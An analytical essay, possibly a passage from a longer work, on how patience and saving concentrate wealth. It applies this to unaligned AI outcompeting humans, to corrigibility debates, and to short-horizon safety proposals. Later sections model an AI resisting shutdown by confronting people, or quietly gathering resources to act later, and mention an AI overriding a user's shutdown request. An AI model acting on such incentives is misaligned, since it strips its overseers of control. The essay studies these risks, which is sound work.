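Paul Christiano extended the argument beyond markets in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He argues that people who care about the distant future have reason to accumulate resources whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. Selection therefore doesn't easily favor selfish goals over altruistic ones, though many people expect evolution to reward selfishness. It favors patience, because people who don't care about the distant future lack this reason to accumulate. His examples include patient investors, who accumulate wealth, people who have more children to influence the future, and politicians who use their influence to shape the government of the next century rather than to win today's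 disputes.

Christiano has to explain why the most patient owners haven't already ended up with everything. One reason he gives is that animals, including humans, rarely choose actions by working backwards from a distant goal. Another is that reproduction copies values badly. A patient person's children may not be patient, and a foundation can grow only by hiring staff who bring their own values, so its purposes drift towards those of the people available for hire. He expects both obstacles to weaken if machine intelligence makes it possible to control the values of the next generation directly. A commenter asked why systems with stable long-term values should survive competition with short-sighted ones. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins an irreversible victory. The commenter answered that the stable systems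 people can build in time might be too inefficient to compete with other designs.

In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson similarly expects competition among firms, nations, religions and other groups to favour those that care about the distant future and can plan for it, until they dominate. He stresses that this is still far off. Farmers needed a lot of cultural selection before they could plan a year ahead by saving seed for the spring, and modern organisations handle modest plans of a few years but fail badly at longer ones. He blames poor incentives, because a failed five-year plan can end a career while a fifty-year plan can support a comfortable one. On his view, patience is an advantage only to those who can also plan well, which may be why it has had so little effect on history so far.

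### Why evolution might favour some impatience

The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, argued that human evolution stopped well short of complete patience. Suppose a mother saves food for her daughter to eat at the age the mother is now. Because the daughter carries half of the mother's genes, a benefit to her counts for only half as much in spreading them. Natural selection therefore favors saving only if the food at least doubles in a generation. For a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, the food has to grow by ln 2 / 28.9, or about 2.4% a year.

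Rogers adds the growth rate of the population, because in a growing population each later birth is a smaller share of the total. He assumes this rate was close to zero over most of prehistory, and proposes that evolution would lead to a long-term interest rate of about 2% a year. The model also predicts that young adults discount the future faster than older adults. For example, a 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit to her survival that arrives in five years at about 5.9% a year, but one that arrives in 20 years at about 3.2%.

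Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, showed that the interest-rate prediction doesn't follow. A 20-year-old who saves for her newborn needs the savings to double in 20 years, which takes about 3.5% a year. A 30-year-old with a newborn needs them to double in 30 years, which takes about 2.3%, so no single interest rate suits both. Rogers's measure of an offspring's evolutionary value also treats all offspring alike, although those who receive more savings are more likely to survive. Robson and Szentes still accept the basic approach, and the halving appears in their own example. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) find in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* that younger people may be "too impatient" and older people "too patient". The exact figure of 2% is therefore doubtful, but there is still a plausible reason for evolution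 to produce impatient parents.

That reason doesn't apply to an agent that copies itself exactly. In Rogers's formula, the relatedness between saver and beneficiary is then 1 instead of one half, so the discount falls to zero in a stable population. Hanson made this point in 1997 and predicted that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction would win out as people found ways other than sex to pass on information. Under the saving rule with σ = 1, an owner who discounts at 2.4% a year and starts with the same wealth as one who discounts at almost zero would hold only about 8% of their combined wealth after a century.

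Exact copying removes only the part of the discount that comes from shared inheritance. An agent with a 2% chance of being destroyed each year still has a reason to discount the future by about 2% a year, unless its copies live far enough apart that a disaster that destroys one leaves the others intact.

### What full automation would change

In the example with 100 households, the patient household owned all the capital, but the other 99 still earned about 72% of the economy's income after subtracting wear on capital, and the patient household's saving raised their wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would remove this protection.

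Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which claims that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. When workers are scarce, extra capital soon becomes less useful, since a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. If the capital stock doubles and the return on it falls by more than half, the owners' combined income falls, while wages rise. They conclude from the historical evidence that returns have usually fallen fast enough for inequality from saving to correct itself.

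Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. Work may still exist and even pay well, but production no longer depends on it, so robots can build and run more robots without needing more workers. Suppose output becomes 0.2K instead of 10√K. With 5% of the machines wearing out each year, the return is 15% however much capital there is. With σ = 1, an owner with a discount rate of 1% then grows 14% richer each year, and one with a rate of 5% grows 10% richer. The patient owner's share of wealth keeps rising, and this doesn't lower anyone's return. Natural resources would eventually limit this growth, but Trammell and Patel note that they now account for only about 5% of income and expect the limit to be far off.

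The share of income that goes to capital would then approach 100%. Trammell and Patel measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. It is now 0.42 in the United States before redistribution. They expect it would settle at a very high level, such as 0.95, if everyone faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth. It would keep rising if some people kept saving more or earning higher returns.

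They say the people who would "inherit the earth" in such a world start out richest, are the most patient or save as if they were, take the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing this way.

Starting wealth comes first partly because catching up takes so long. With σ = 1 and equal returns, an owner whose annual discount rate is four percentage points lower takes about 173 years to overtake someone who starts a thousand times richer. If the richer owner's annual return is also four points higher, the patient owner never catches up. Trammell and Patel think such gaps in returns may persist, because the fastest-growing firms often stay private and sell shares only to large investors. In the United States, privately held firms owned 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and own 19% now. Better financial services may narrow the gap, but Trammell and Patel doubt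 they will close it.

Under the Kelly rule, the right amount of risk is the amount that maximises the average growth of the logarithm of wealth. For someone who can bet repeatedly at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, this means staking 20% of their wealth on heads each time. Their wealth then typically grows by about 2% a toss. If they stake 5%, it grows by less than 1%, and if they stake half, it shrinks by about 3%, even though the bigger stake has a higher average payoff. Trammell and Patel argue that, if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who roughly follow this rule eventually own almost everything.

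Patience has to last for generations, so commitment matters. Fortunes have often ended when an heir spent them, and a family without wages to save from could hardly rebuild one. Owners therefore have a reason to tie up their wealth in trusts that pay heirs slowly. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI agents may find it easier than people to bind themselves to a policy.

The whole argument assumes that property rights survive the transition, which some critics doubt, and that the rich do not become unprecedentedly generous.

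### Taxes and spending floors

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a progressive tax on capital, which takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes. With σ = 1, a tax of four percentage points a year on the patient owner's wealth alone would exactly cancel the four-point gap in the earlier example. Such a tax would harm growth more than it would today. When growth comes from capital itself, less saving slows it permanently, whereas today long-run growth comes mostly from labour-saving technology.

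A note from January 2026 discusses a flat tax on consumption, paid back to everyone in equal amounts. Its appeal is that it takes the same proportion of spending whenever people spend, so it gives nobody a reason to save less. But for the same reason, it doesn't slow the growth of the patient owner's wealth, and capital would still become completely concentrated. To prevent that, a tax would have to take a larger share of future wealth from those who have more.

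They particularly favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own later consumption, and about half of what they leave is money they did not live to spend. An inheritance tax should therefore do less to discourage saving than a tax on the living.

Countries would have to coordinate their taxes, because owners can move new investment to wherever taxes are lower. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and puts all new investment into the second after the first raises its tax. The second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. A country that attracted most of the world's capital might also soon grow too large for others to punish. Land can't move, but a tax on natural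 resources could raise no more than their share of income, about 5%.

Another option is to require people to spend. American foundations must already spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel suggest a similar minimum for individuals. It could apply each year, or over a lifetime through a cap on inheritances. If the government confiscates whatever people were required to spend but didn't, the rule works like a 100% tax on saving above a certain level.

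They also think that a floor of 5% would be almost meaningless if returns were many times higher. Under the saving rule, this is true only for some values of σ. Suppose the return is 50% and most owners have a discount rate of 5%. If their σ is 1, they spend 5% of their wealth a year, so a foundation that spends the required 5% grows as fast as they do and gains no share. If their σ is 2, they spend 27.5%, and the same foundation grows twice as fast as they do. A regulator would therefore have to base the floor on what other owners spend, and might have to raise it as returns rose.

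Trammell and Patel also consider a maximum spending rate. Without some other form of redistribution, a cap might be needed to stop the poorest people from spending the assets that they and their heirs would have to live on.

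## Whether AI that serves impatient people must fall behind

A far-sighted rival can gain on impatient people by saving more than they do. This is a problem for anyone who relies on AI to keep up with such rivals, because an AI that does what impatient people want may spend their resources, while an unaligned AI with long-term goals saves everything. Christiano listed this among eleven ways his strategy-stealing assumption could fail, but he expected the damage to be limited.

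### Christiano's one-time advantage

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the AI uses everything it has to influence the future and the humans use only a tenth, Christiano wouldn't find it surprising if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence. (The exact figure is 1 part in 10.9, or about 9%.)

Christiano suggests counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. Someone who wants to devote 40% of her resources to near-term pleasures and 60% to the distant future can then be treated as two people. One spends the 40% and leaves the competition. The other has as much reason to save as any unaligned AI and can copy its strategy. The AI gains a one-time advantage, because fewer resources compete with it, but its lead doesn't keep growing. He adds that a majority might even recover the loss, for example by taxing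 savers.

Some preferences don't fit this division. People care how they acquire resources, and an AI without such scruples could grow faster. If scruples limit the human side's growth to 5% a year while its rival grows at 6%, people who start with half of all resources have about 28% after a century, even if they save everything. Christiano thinks strong scruples probably do break his assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. People also want to stay alive and in touch with one another, which gives an unaligned AI ways to threaten or manipulate them. He mostly expects these complications to be small, because he thinks short-term preferences are largely compatible with defence and gathering resources, but he isn't confident.

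### Whether an AI should respect its user's mistakes

Dai called this treatment "too glib". If people would, after enough thought, wish they had given the long term more weight, then their early spending is a loss by their own standards. Even a one-time advantage for unaligned AI could then mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano agreed that he worries about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, especially that they will hand their resources to some unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, which is worse than dropping out of the competition.

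Dai's deeper objection concerned corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Christiano hoped to achieve this with AI that respects its user's short-term preferences. But Dai argued that users make many mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid. An AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the user's real goals and plans for them with superhuman skill, and unaligned AIs can exploit the difference. Dai concluded that respecting short-term preferences is in fundamental tension with succeeding in the long run.

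Christiano replied that the short-term preference he had in mind was something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not an instruction to start a car company because car companies are profitable. A user can want this influence today without knowing yet what it is for, and an AI that carries out the request will save and invest much as a patient agent would. Even an AI that understood nothing about its user should, in Christiano's view, do no worse than one looking for strategies that are useful for many long-term goals.

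Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that a vague notion of "short-term" let Christiano rely on narrow wishes when arguing that the AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow examples belonged to methods for training an intermediate system, which are not meant to exceed the overseer's abilities. The AI that people finally deploy would learn from a smarter AI, whose judgement of resources would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know.

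Dai also asked what happens if the user fails to see that something is worth having, such as a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano thought that a user who expects other agents' resources to be more useful would want the AI to gather the same ones. Dai compared this to a chess game against a superhuman AI, where a player may know that the opponent is getting into better positions and still be unable to respond, except by handing every move to an AI that plays directly to win. They did not settle the question. A perfectly patient player would be just as helpless, so the chess example is mostly about ability and control, though it does show that patience alone doesn't make an agent good at accumulating resources.

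### Six senses of "short"

Issa Rice found the exchange confusing and listed six ways a preference can be short or long. The table gives Rice's list with Christiano's answers.

| What varies | Short | Long | What Christiano meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The near future, or heavy discounting | The distant future | Short |
| What the AI optimizes | The user's estimate of how good the next action is | The future as a whole, for the sake of a goal | Short |
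| Reflection | What the user wants now | What the user would want after much thought | Long |
| Reach of the search | The AI misses distant consequences | The AI finds them | Separate question |
| Object of the AI's aim | Whatever the user wants, even if that changes | The particular things the user happens to want | Separate question |
| Checking | The user can follow the AI's reasoning unaided | The user can only evaluate it with help from other AIs | Neither |

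Christiano has in mind wants that concern the near future and that the user would endorse after much thought. Another commenter objected that an AI serving such wants would bring its user junk food, since people like the taste, on reflection, and avoid it only because of its later effects. Extending the "near future" to about a hundred years would solve this, but the AI would then ignore whatever the user thought about longer periods. Christiano answered that he meant preferences about what happens soon, and that users judge near-term outcomes partly by their later consequences. His usual examples are gaining control, knowledge and resources.

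On this reading, the AI is as patient as its user would be on reflection. If the user would then care about the next century, the AI will save for it, whatever the user wants today. If the user would be impatient even on reflection, the AI has no reason to save.

The AI may also have to overrule requests. Rice noted that people who have reflected will disagree with their present selves about many things, so an AI that follows the reflective version may well leave the present user unhappy. Dai gave the example of a user who tries to press a shutdown button when the AI thinks the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano expects an AI that understands people well to be right on average when it departs from what they ask, but he allows that designers may want to enforce corrigibility in every case anyway, for robustness. With savings, an AI that releases money whenever its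 user asks does nothing to protect the user from impatience, but if it refuses, it is no longer fully under the user's control.

### Spending once and spending every year

Suppose the human side and an unaligned AI each start with half of all resources and earn the same return, and the AI saves everything. If the human side spends 40% of its resources at once, it has 30% of the original total against the AI's 50%, or 37.5% of what remains. The loss is "one-time" only if the human side saves everything from then on, so that both sides grow at the same rate and its share stays at 37.5%.

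Now suppose that the human side instead spends an extra 2% of its resources every year.

| Years | Human share after spending 40% at once | Human share with an extra 2% spent each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| 25 | 37.5% | 37.6% |
| 50 | 37.5% | 26.7% |
| 100 | 37.5% | 11.7% |
| 500 | 37.5% | 0.004% |

For the first 25 years, the yearly spending looks like the milder choice. After that it is worse, and the share can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

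Starting with a large majority only delays the decline. If the human side starts with 99% of all resources, as in Christiano's example, spending an extra 2% a year brings its share down to half after about 227 years and to 0.4% after 500. A majority that plans to tax savers therefore has to do so while it is still a majority. After the single bout of spending, one levy of 20% on the AI's resources, paid to the human side, would bring the human side back to half, but yearly overspending would need a levy of about 1% every year.

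People can spend forever and still reduce their share of wealth only as much as a single expense would. Suppose the human side and the other side each start with 100 units and earn 5% a year. The other side spends nothing, while the human side spends 2 units every year, which is 2% of its wealth in the first year and a shrinking fraction afterwards. An endowment of 40 units would pay for all of this spending, since 5% of 40 is 2, and the remaining 60 units could grow untouched. The human share then approaches 37.5%, as it would if people had spent 40 units on the first day. The share falls towards zero only if spending keeps pace with wealth, as it does under the saving rule, where an owner consumes a constant fraction of wealth each year.

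Human wants may be small compared with future wealth, in which case impatience would reduce the human share of that wealth only slightly. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano says people rarely want to spend a significant fraction of civilization's resources on themselves. If AI raised the return on capital to 50% a year, an endowment of 4 units would fund spending of 2 units a year, and the human share would fall only from 50% to 49%.

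This reply is weaker if wants grow. At a 5% return, meeting wants that start at 2 units and grow by 3% a year would take an endowment of 100 units, which is everything the human side has. At a 50% return, it would take only 4.3 units. Growing wants can therefore be met as long as returns stay well above their growth rate. But some wants are likely to grow as fast as wealth. The price of a house on the best beach rises with what other people can pay, so an owner who insists on having it may spend as large a fraction of a great fortune as of a modest one.

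### Keeping savings out of reach

Christiano's division of a person into two parts works only if the near-term part can't draw on the long-term part's savings, but real people have access to all their savings. Suppose the human side spends 40% at once, as before, and afterwards spends an extra 0.1% of its savings each year, which is too little to notice in any one year. Its share falls from 37.5% to about 35% after 100 years and 27% after 500.

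People could delegate saving to an AI. They might tell it to invest 60% of what they own and never release more than a fixed amount a year, much as some families use trusts. Delegation helps people who save too little because they forget, panic or forecast badly, and AI may make a real difference for them. It also helps people who know they will want to spend too much, provided they give the instruction while they feel patient and cannot cancel it when they are tempted.

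Dai listed people who will later want to cancel their plans as a separate way for the strategy-stealing assumption to fail. He wrote that the claim of a one-time advantage may be false if human values are not consistent over time. Suppose someone with a 50% share decides one January to spend an extra 2% that year and never again. If she keeps to that plan, her share falls to 49.5%. If she makes the same decision every January for a century, her share falls to about 12%, although she never planned more than one year of extra spending.

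### Principals who are groups

An AI may act for a household, a company or a country whose members differ in patience. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, cite evidence that individual discount rates range from 0 to 70% a year. They ask what discount rate such a group has as a whole if it divides a given amount of consumption in each period efficiently, meaning that no other division over time would make one member better off without making another worse off.

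They find that the group's rate is an average of its members' rates, weighted by how willing each member is to let consumption rise and fall. A member who insists on the same consumption every year has no weight, because any change in the group's total falls on the others. Under the usual assumption that people become more tolerant of such changes as they consume more, the group's rate is lower for years further in the future. Impatient members consume more early and patient members consume more late. An investment that pays off in the distant future therefore benefits mostly the patient, and the group should judge it at their lower rate.

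One of their examples has two members with discount rates of 20% and 5%, both very willing to shift consumption between years (σ = 0.1). The group's rate stays close to 20% for the first several years, passes the midpoint after about nine, and is close to 5% after twelve. *Discounting under disagreement* reaches a similar result for a group that delegates a productive resource to a planner, where the group's rate in the long run is that of its most patient member. Gollier and Zeckhauser show that a richer group is more patient at every horizon if its patient members are the ones whose tolerance for changes in consumption rises faster as they consume more.

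Against a patient rival, a group with mixed discount rates keeps a much larger share of wealth than a group whose members all have the average rate. Suppose a group of two owns as much as an unaligned AI whose discount rate is 1%, everyone has σ = 1, and everyone earns the same return. If both members have a rate of 3%, the group's share falls from 50% to about 12% after 100 years and continues towards zero. If one has a rate of 1% and the other 5%, the average is the same, but the group's share is about 34% after 100 years and never falls below a third. The mixed group's loss is one-time, as Christiano proposed for a single person, because the patient and impatient preferences now belong to different people with separate savings.

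The group keeps its third because of its patient member, who owns about 98% of the group's wealth after 100 years. An AI that reports to the group as a whole could show good results even though most of its principals had spent nearly all their wealth. This is Becker's result on a small scale, with the most patient member in place of the most patient household.

A group often has to choose one thing for everybody, such as a public budget, a climate policy or the size of a shared reserve. It then can't give impatient members their consumption early and patient members theirs late. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of this research, treats private and common consumption separately. The difficulties are worst when consumption is common.

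Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of a couple called Constantine and Patience, who always consume together and maximise the sum of their utilities. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 per day and Patience has 0.8. Offered 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, and take the 10 today. Offered 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after, they compare 10 × 1.3 = 13 with 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, and plan to wait. But when tomorrow comes, the first calculation applies again and they take the 10. Together they abandon their plan to wait, although each of them would choose consistently alone.

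Jackson and Yariv prove that this applies beyond adding up utilities. They consider smooth rules that combine the preferences of people with different discount factors into one collective preference. If such a rule respects unanimity (it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does) and is time-consistent (delaying both options equally never changes which is better), it must follow one member's preferences and ignore everyone else's. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), shows that voting doesn't solve the problem, because non-dictatorial voting methods give intransitive decisions. A group might choose plan A over plan B, B over C, and C over A, so whoever sets the order of the votes could decide the outcome.

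In laboratory experiments, the same team asked subjects to choose on behalf of strangers whose discount factors differed. About three quarters of the subjects showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. They had nothing to gain by being impatient, so the inconsistency probably came from trying to be fair to everyone.

The theorem's definition of consistency requires a group to judge a delay the same way whenever it considers it, which leaves one way to avoid the theorem's result. Constantine and Patience could draw up a plan on the first day, using that day's weights throughout, and stick to it. These weights imply a discount factor of 0.65 between the first day and the second, but about 0.80 between the eleventh and the twelfth, because by then Constantine's preferences count for almost nothing. The plan is consistent, and in the long run it follows Patience's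 preferences. An AI could carry it out only if it ignored the couple's requests to reopen the question, which they would make every morning.

### Whether losing share is a loss to the impatient

Someone who thinks carefully about the future, understands all of these figures and still prefers to consume now loses nothing by her own standards. She gives up future resources for present ones that she values more, and an AI that refused to help would serve her worse. Christiano relies on a similar standard when he defines a person's actual preferences as the ones she would most want an AI to satisfy. Dai argues that losing share is a loss by people's own standards, but this assumes that they would put more weight on the long term after reflection.

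Nobody knows how many people would still be impatient after reflection. Christiano doubts that any particular process of reflection defines what a person really wants, since she might come out of it selfish and opposed to her present values. He still calls an idealised process of reflection the best available way to capture actual preferences, because any improvement on it could be made part of it. His view allows that some people would be as impatient after reflecting as they were before.

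The better answer to the contented spender is that other people bear much of the loss. At a return of 5% a year, one unit left alone for a century becomes about 131 units. Someone who discounts at 7% would rather consume the one unit now than leave the 131 to whoever is alive then. Those people don't take part in the decision, and she values each unit of their consumption at less than a hundredth of a unit of her own. Her endorsement of this exchange on reflection shows only that it is good for her.

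Christiano's own views give this answer some support. In explaining why he isn't much troubled when values change between generations, he says he should empathize with the next generation because he might well have been in its place. By the same reasoning, he would have to take into account what the next generation loses when its parents spend its share.

A defender of the impatient can reply that later people may still be rich. With 5% growth and an extra 2% spent each year, the human side holds 12% of all resources after a century, but that is about 17 times what it started with. Parents who leave their children 17 times as much as they had themselves don't normally wrong them just because they could have left 131 times as much. This would be a good reply if resources only bought comfort.

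But a large share of resources also protects the people who hold it. Christiano notes that a large coalition of humans doesn't have to match an unaligned minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. People who inherit 99% of all resources can do this, but people who inherit 12% probably can't, however comfortable they are, and would depend on the restraint of whoever holds the other 88%.

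The outcome depends a great deal on who the patient owners are. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano was cheerful about near-term preferences losing influence, because he expected people's long-term preferences to resemble their stated moral views. As *Should we expect the future to be good* points out, his argument presumably assumes that each generation's values guide the creation of the next. If the patient owners are other humans with decent hopes for the future, the descendants of the impatient may do well enough under them. But if the patient owner is an AI that wants something no human wants, even careful human savers are harmed by their neighbours' impatience, because it shrinks the coalition that might have restrained the AI.

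## How patient an agent must be before saving pays

In the simple savings model, an owner can consume the stock at any time and should let it grow only if βG is above 1. The owner of a factory, a toll bridge or a data centre can consume only what the asset produces, so money put into it has to earn back its cost within the owner's horizon. How long this takes depends on the return, so the horizon an agent needs depends on how fast resources grow around it, as does the discount factor it needs in the simple model.

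### The last stretch before a deadline

*Notes on Optimal Control Theory* (Calogero, 2020) describes a factory whose owner can sell the output or reinvest it to expand, and wants the highest total sales by a fixed date. Suppose each unit of capacity produces r units of output a year, and each reinvested unit of output permanently adds one unit of capacity. With s years left, selling a unit of output adds 1 to total sales, while reinvesting it adds r a year for s years, or rs in total. Reinvesting is therefore better when s is greater than 1/r.

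This calculation assumes that the owner sells everything the new capacity produces. Earlier, the owner could reinvest that output too, which makes expanding more worthwhile. The best plan is therefore to reinvest everything until 1/r years before the end and then sell everything. Calogero proves this for r = 1, where an owner with a horizon of one period or less never invests.

| Yearly return | Final stretch of selling | Years of investing with a 5-year horizon | Years of investing with a 30-year horizon |
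|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 years | 0 | 20 |
| 25% | 4 years | 1 | 26 |
| 100% | 1 year | 4 | 29 |
| 1,000% | 5 weeks | 4.9 | 29.9 |

At a return of 100% a year, compounded continuously, capacity grows about 2.7-fold each year. An owner with a five-year horizon who invests for four years and then sells for one sells about 55 units for each unit of starting capacity, while an owner who sells from the start sells 5. At a return of 5%, the same owner never invests.

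This matters for proposals to make AI safe by giving it a short horizon, because a horizon that prevents accumulation where resources grow slowly may not prevent it where they grow quickly. Suppose a program can double its servers every hour and gets value only from the servers working on its task. Its final stretch, when it stops expanding and puts every server on the task, is about 1.4 hours. With a one-hour horizon it would never expand, but with a one-day horizon it would expand for more than 22 hours.

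The final stretch is longer if investment takes more steps to pay off. In another of Calogero's models, machines can build either more machines or the capacity to make consumer goods, and the owner cares only about consumer goods. The best plan is to build more machines until 2/r years before the end. That is 40 years before the end when r is 5% and two years when r is 100%. With a five-year horizon and r at 100%, the owner therefore builds more machines for three years instead of four.

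Now suppose the owner also discounts the future at a rate ρ. A unit invested with s years left is then worth r(1 − e^(−ρs))/ρ. However long the horizon, this never reaches r/ρ, so an owner whose discount rate is at or above the return never invests. If the return is higher, the final stretch lasts

−ln(1 − ρ/r)/ρ

years. At a return of 5%, it lengthens from 20 years with no discounting to about 40 with a discount rate of 4%, and to about 80 with a rate of 4.9%. At a return of 100%, an owner with a discount rate of 50% needs a horizon of only 1.4 years. This owner gives a reward five years away about 8% of its full weight, which most people would call very impatient, and still reinvests everything for the first 3.6 years of a five-year horizon.

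### Risks that look like impatience

An agent may also decline to save because it doubts it will survive to benefit. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, gave economists the standard method for handling this, which weights the value of future consumption by the chance of surviving to enjoy it. If the risk is constant and known, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), where h is the yearly hazard rate. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, points out that a risk-neutral agent should then discount as if it had a constant discount rate of h.

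The discount rate ρ and the hazard rate h add, because e^(−ρt) times e^(−ht) is e^(−(ρ+h)t). An agent with a discount rate of 1% that faces a 6% yearly hazard will therefore reject any investment that returns less than 7%, just like an agent that faces no hazard and discounts at 7%. A discount rate can also be interpreted as a hazard rate. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) interpret the discount factor in reinforcement learning as the probability that the episode continues for another step, so training with a factor of 0.99 prepares an agent for episodes that have a 1% chance of ending at each step.

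The risk of theft or expropriation leads to the same threshold, since an investment yields a return only while its owner still has it. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives as examples an animal whose food store a rival might raid and a lender whose debtor might default. The lender should demand interest to match the risk.

Shutdown and theft have different effects on an agent that cares about something other than its own activity. Someone who plants an oak wood for her grandchildren has no reason to discount its value for the chance that she dies first, but she should discount it for the chance of fire. An AI that wants there to be more oak trees, and doesn't mind who plants them, should discount for shutdown only to the extent that its resources would then stop being used to grow oaks.

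*Why wait?* (2026), which compares waiting decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, lists diminishing returns and subsistence thresholds among the other conditions that observers often mistake for discounting. As an example of a subsistence threshold, a family that has 1.1 tonnes of grain and needs one tonne to survive the winter can plant only 0.1 tonnes, even if the family is perfectly patient and each seed yields ten.

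### Spending early or buying security first

An agent that can't reduce the risk of losing its stock should spend earlier, but one that can may do better to reduce the risk first. Suppose an investment returns 8% a year, the owner's discount rate is 2%, and thieves take the stock with a yearly hazard of 7%. The owner needs a return above 9%, the sum of the discount rate and the hazard, so the owner spends everything. Now suppose guards would cost 1% of the stock a year and reduce the hazard to 2%. The return falls to 7%, but the owner now needs only 4%, so the owner hires the guards and invests. An owner with a discount rate of 10% spends everything in both cases.

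*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question (2026)* models an AI that receives a reward r at each step, while people may shut it down with probability p. If the AI tolerates this risk, its future is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), where γ is its discount factor, so the risk lowers its effective discount factor to γ(1 − p). It could instead confront people at once, at some loss to itself. If confrontation were certain to remove the risk, the AI's future would be worth r/(1 − γ), and it would accept a loss no larger than the difference between the two values. The table shows this for a reward of 1 a year and a 5% yearly chance of shutdown.

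| Discount factor | Value with no risk | Value with a 5% yearly risk | Most it would give up to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 16.8 | 83.2 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 in this situation makes the same saving decisions as a safe agent with a factor of about 0.94. But the safe agent has no reason to fight anyone, while the threatened agent would give up 83 years' worth of reward to be safe. This is Thornley's point about patience and shutdown applied to an ongoing risk. People therefore can't make a patient AI harmless just by making its future uncertain. Doing so may stop the AI from making slow investments while giving it a strong reason to remove the threat.

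Whether it acts on this reason depends on its chance of success and on what else it values. In the model, an agent's values may count so heavily against confrontation that confronting people is never its best choice. The model also assumes the agent chooses once between confronting people now and never doing so, which makes sense if nothing changes with time. An agent that is becoming more capable might do better to gather resources quietly and act later, provided its chance of success grows fast enough to outweigh the yearly risk of being shut down.

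### Goals that an agent can complete

Beyond a certain point, some goals stop benefiting from more resources. Suppose an agent wants to consume one unit a year forever and has no use for more. It has 10 units, which earn 5% a year, so the interest covers only half of what it wants. If it consumes one unit a year from the start, it runs out after about 14 years. If it first consumes nothing for about 14 years, its stock grows to 20 units, and the interest then covers one unit a year forever.

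The agent should save first if its discount rate is below 5%, and consume first if the rate is above 5%. Limiting the agent's wants hasn't changed how patient it must be to start saving, but it has changed where the saving stops, since an agent with unlimited wants would keep saving past 20 units.

A deadline can remove the reason to start early. In Calogero's example, a firm must deliver an order by a fixed date. Producing faster raises the cost of each unit, and storing finished goods costs money every day. Suppose the order is for 100 units, producing u units a day costs u², and storage costs 1 per unit per day. If the deadline allows, the cheapest plan takes 20 days. With a 30-day deadline, the firm waits ten days, then gradually speeds up from zero to ten units a day. With a deadline a year away, it waits 345 days before starting. With only ten days, it starts immediately at 7.5 units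 a day and speeds up to 12.5.

With a longer horizon, the firm here spends more time idle and does not accumulate more, because it gains nothing from a 101st unit. But Calogero's firm knows that its plan will work. A firm that was unsure might want spare machines, a second supplier and a contact in the customs office, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker wants to keep counting its 32 paperclips.

An agent with a goal it can complete also has more to lose from risky ways of gathering resources. Suppose the firm has a 98% chance of delivering on time, and could seize a competitor's factory in a raid that succeeds 90% of the time and ruins the firm otherwise. Even if success made delivery certain, the raid would lower the firm's overall chance to 90%. An owner who wanted as much output as possible would go ahead if a successful raid meant a hundred times as much output. So a goal that an agent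 can complete discourages large gambles but still allows safe precautions that use few resources.

### Planning to save later

An agent that discounts by the same factor each period never has a reason to abandon its plan just because time has passed. As Fedus and colleagues note, Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that no other way of discounting by delay alone has this property. They also cite a large body of experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount hyperbolically. A reward t years away then has a weight of

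1/(1 + kt)

where a larger k means steeper discounting. The weight falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who offers you $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million. If the stranger instead offers $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. An agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.2 per day makes the same choices. It values tomorrow's $1.1 million at only about $917,000 today, so it takes the million now. A year ahead, the extra day reduces the value by less than 0.3%, so the agent waits for the extra $100,000.

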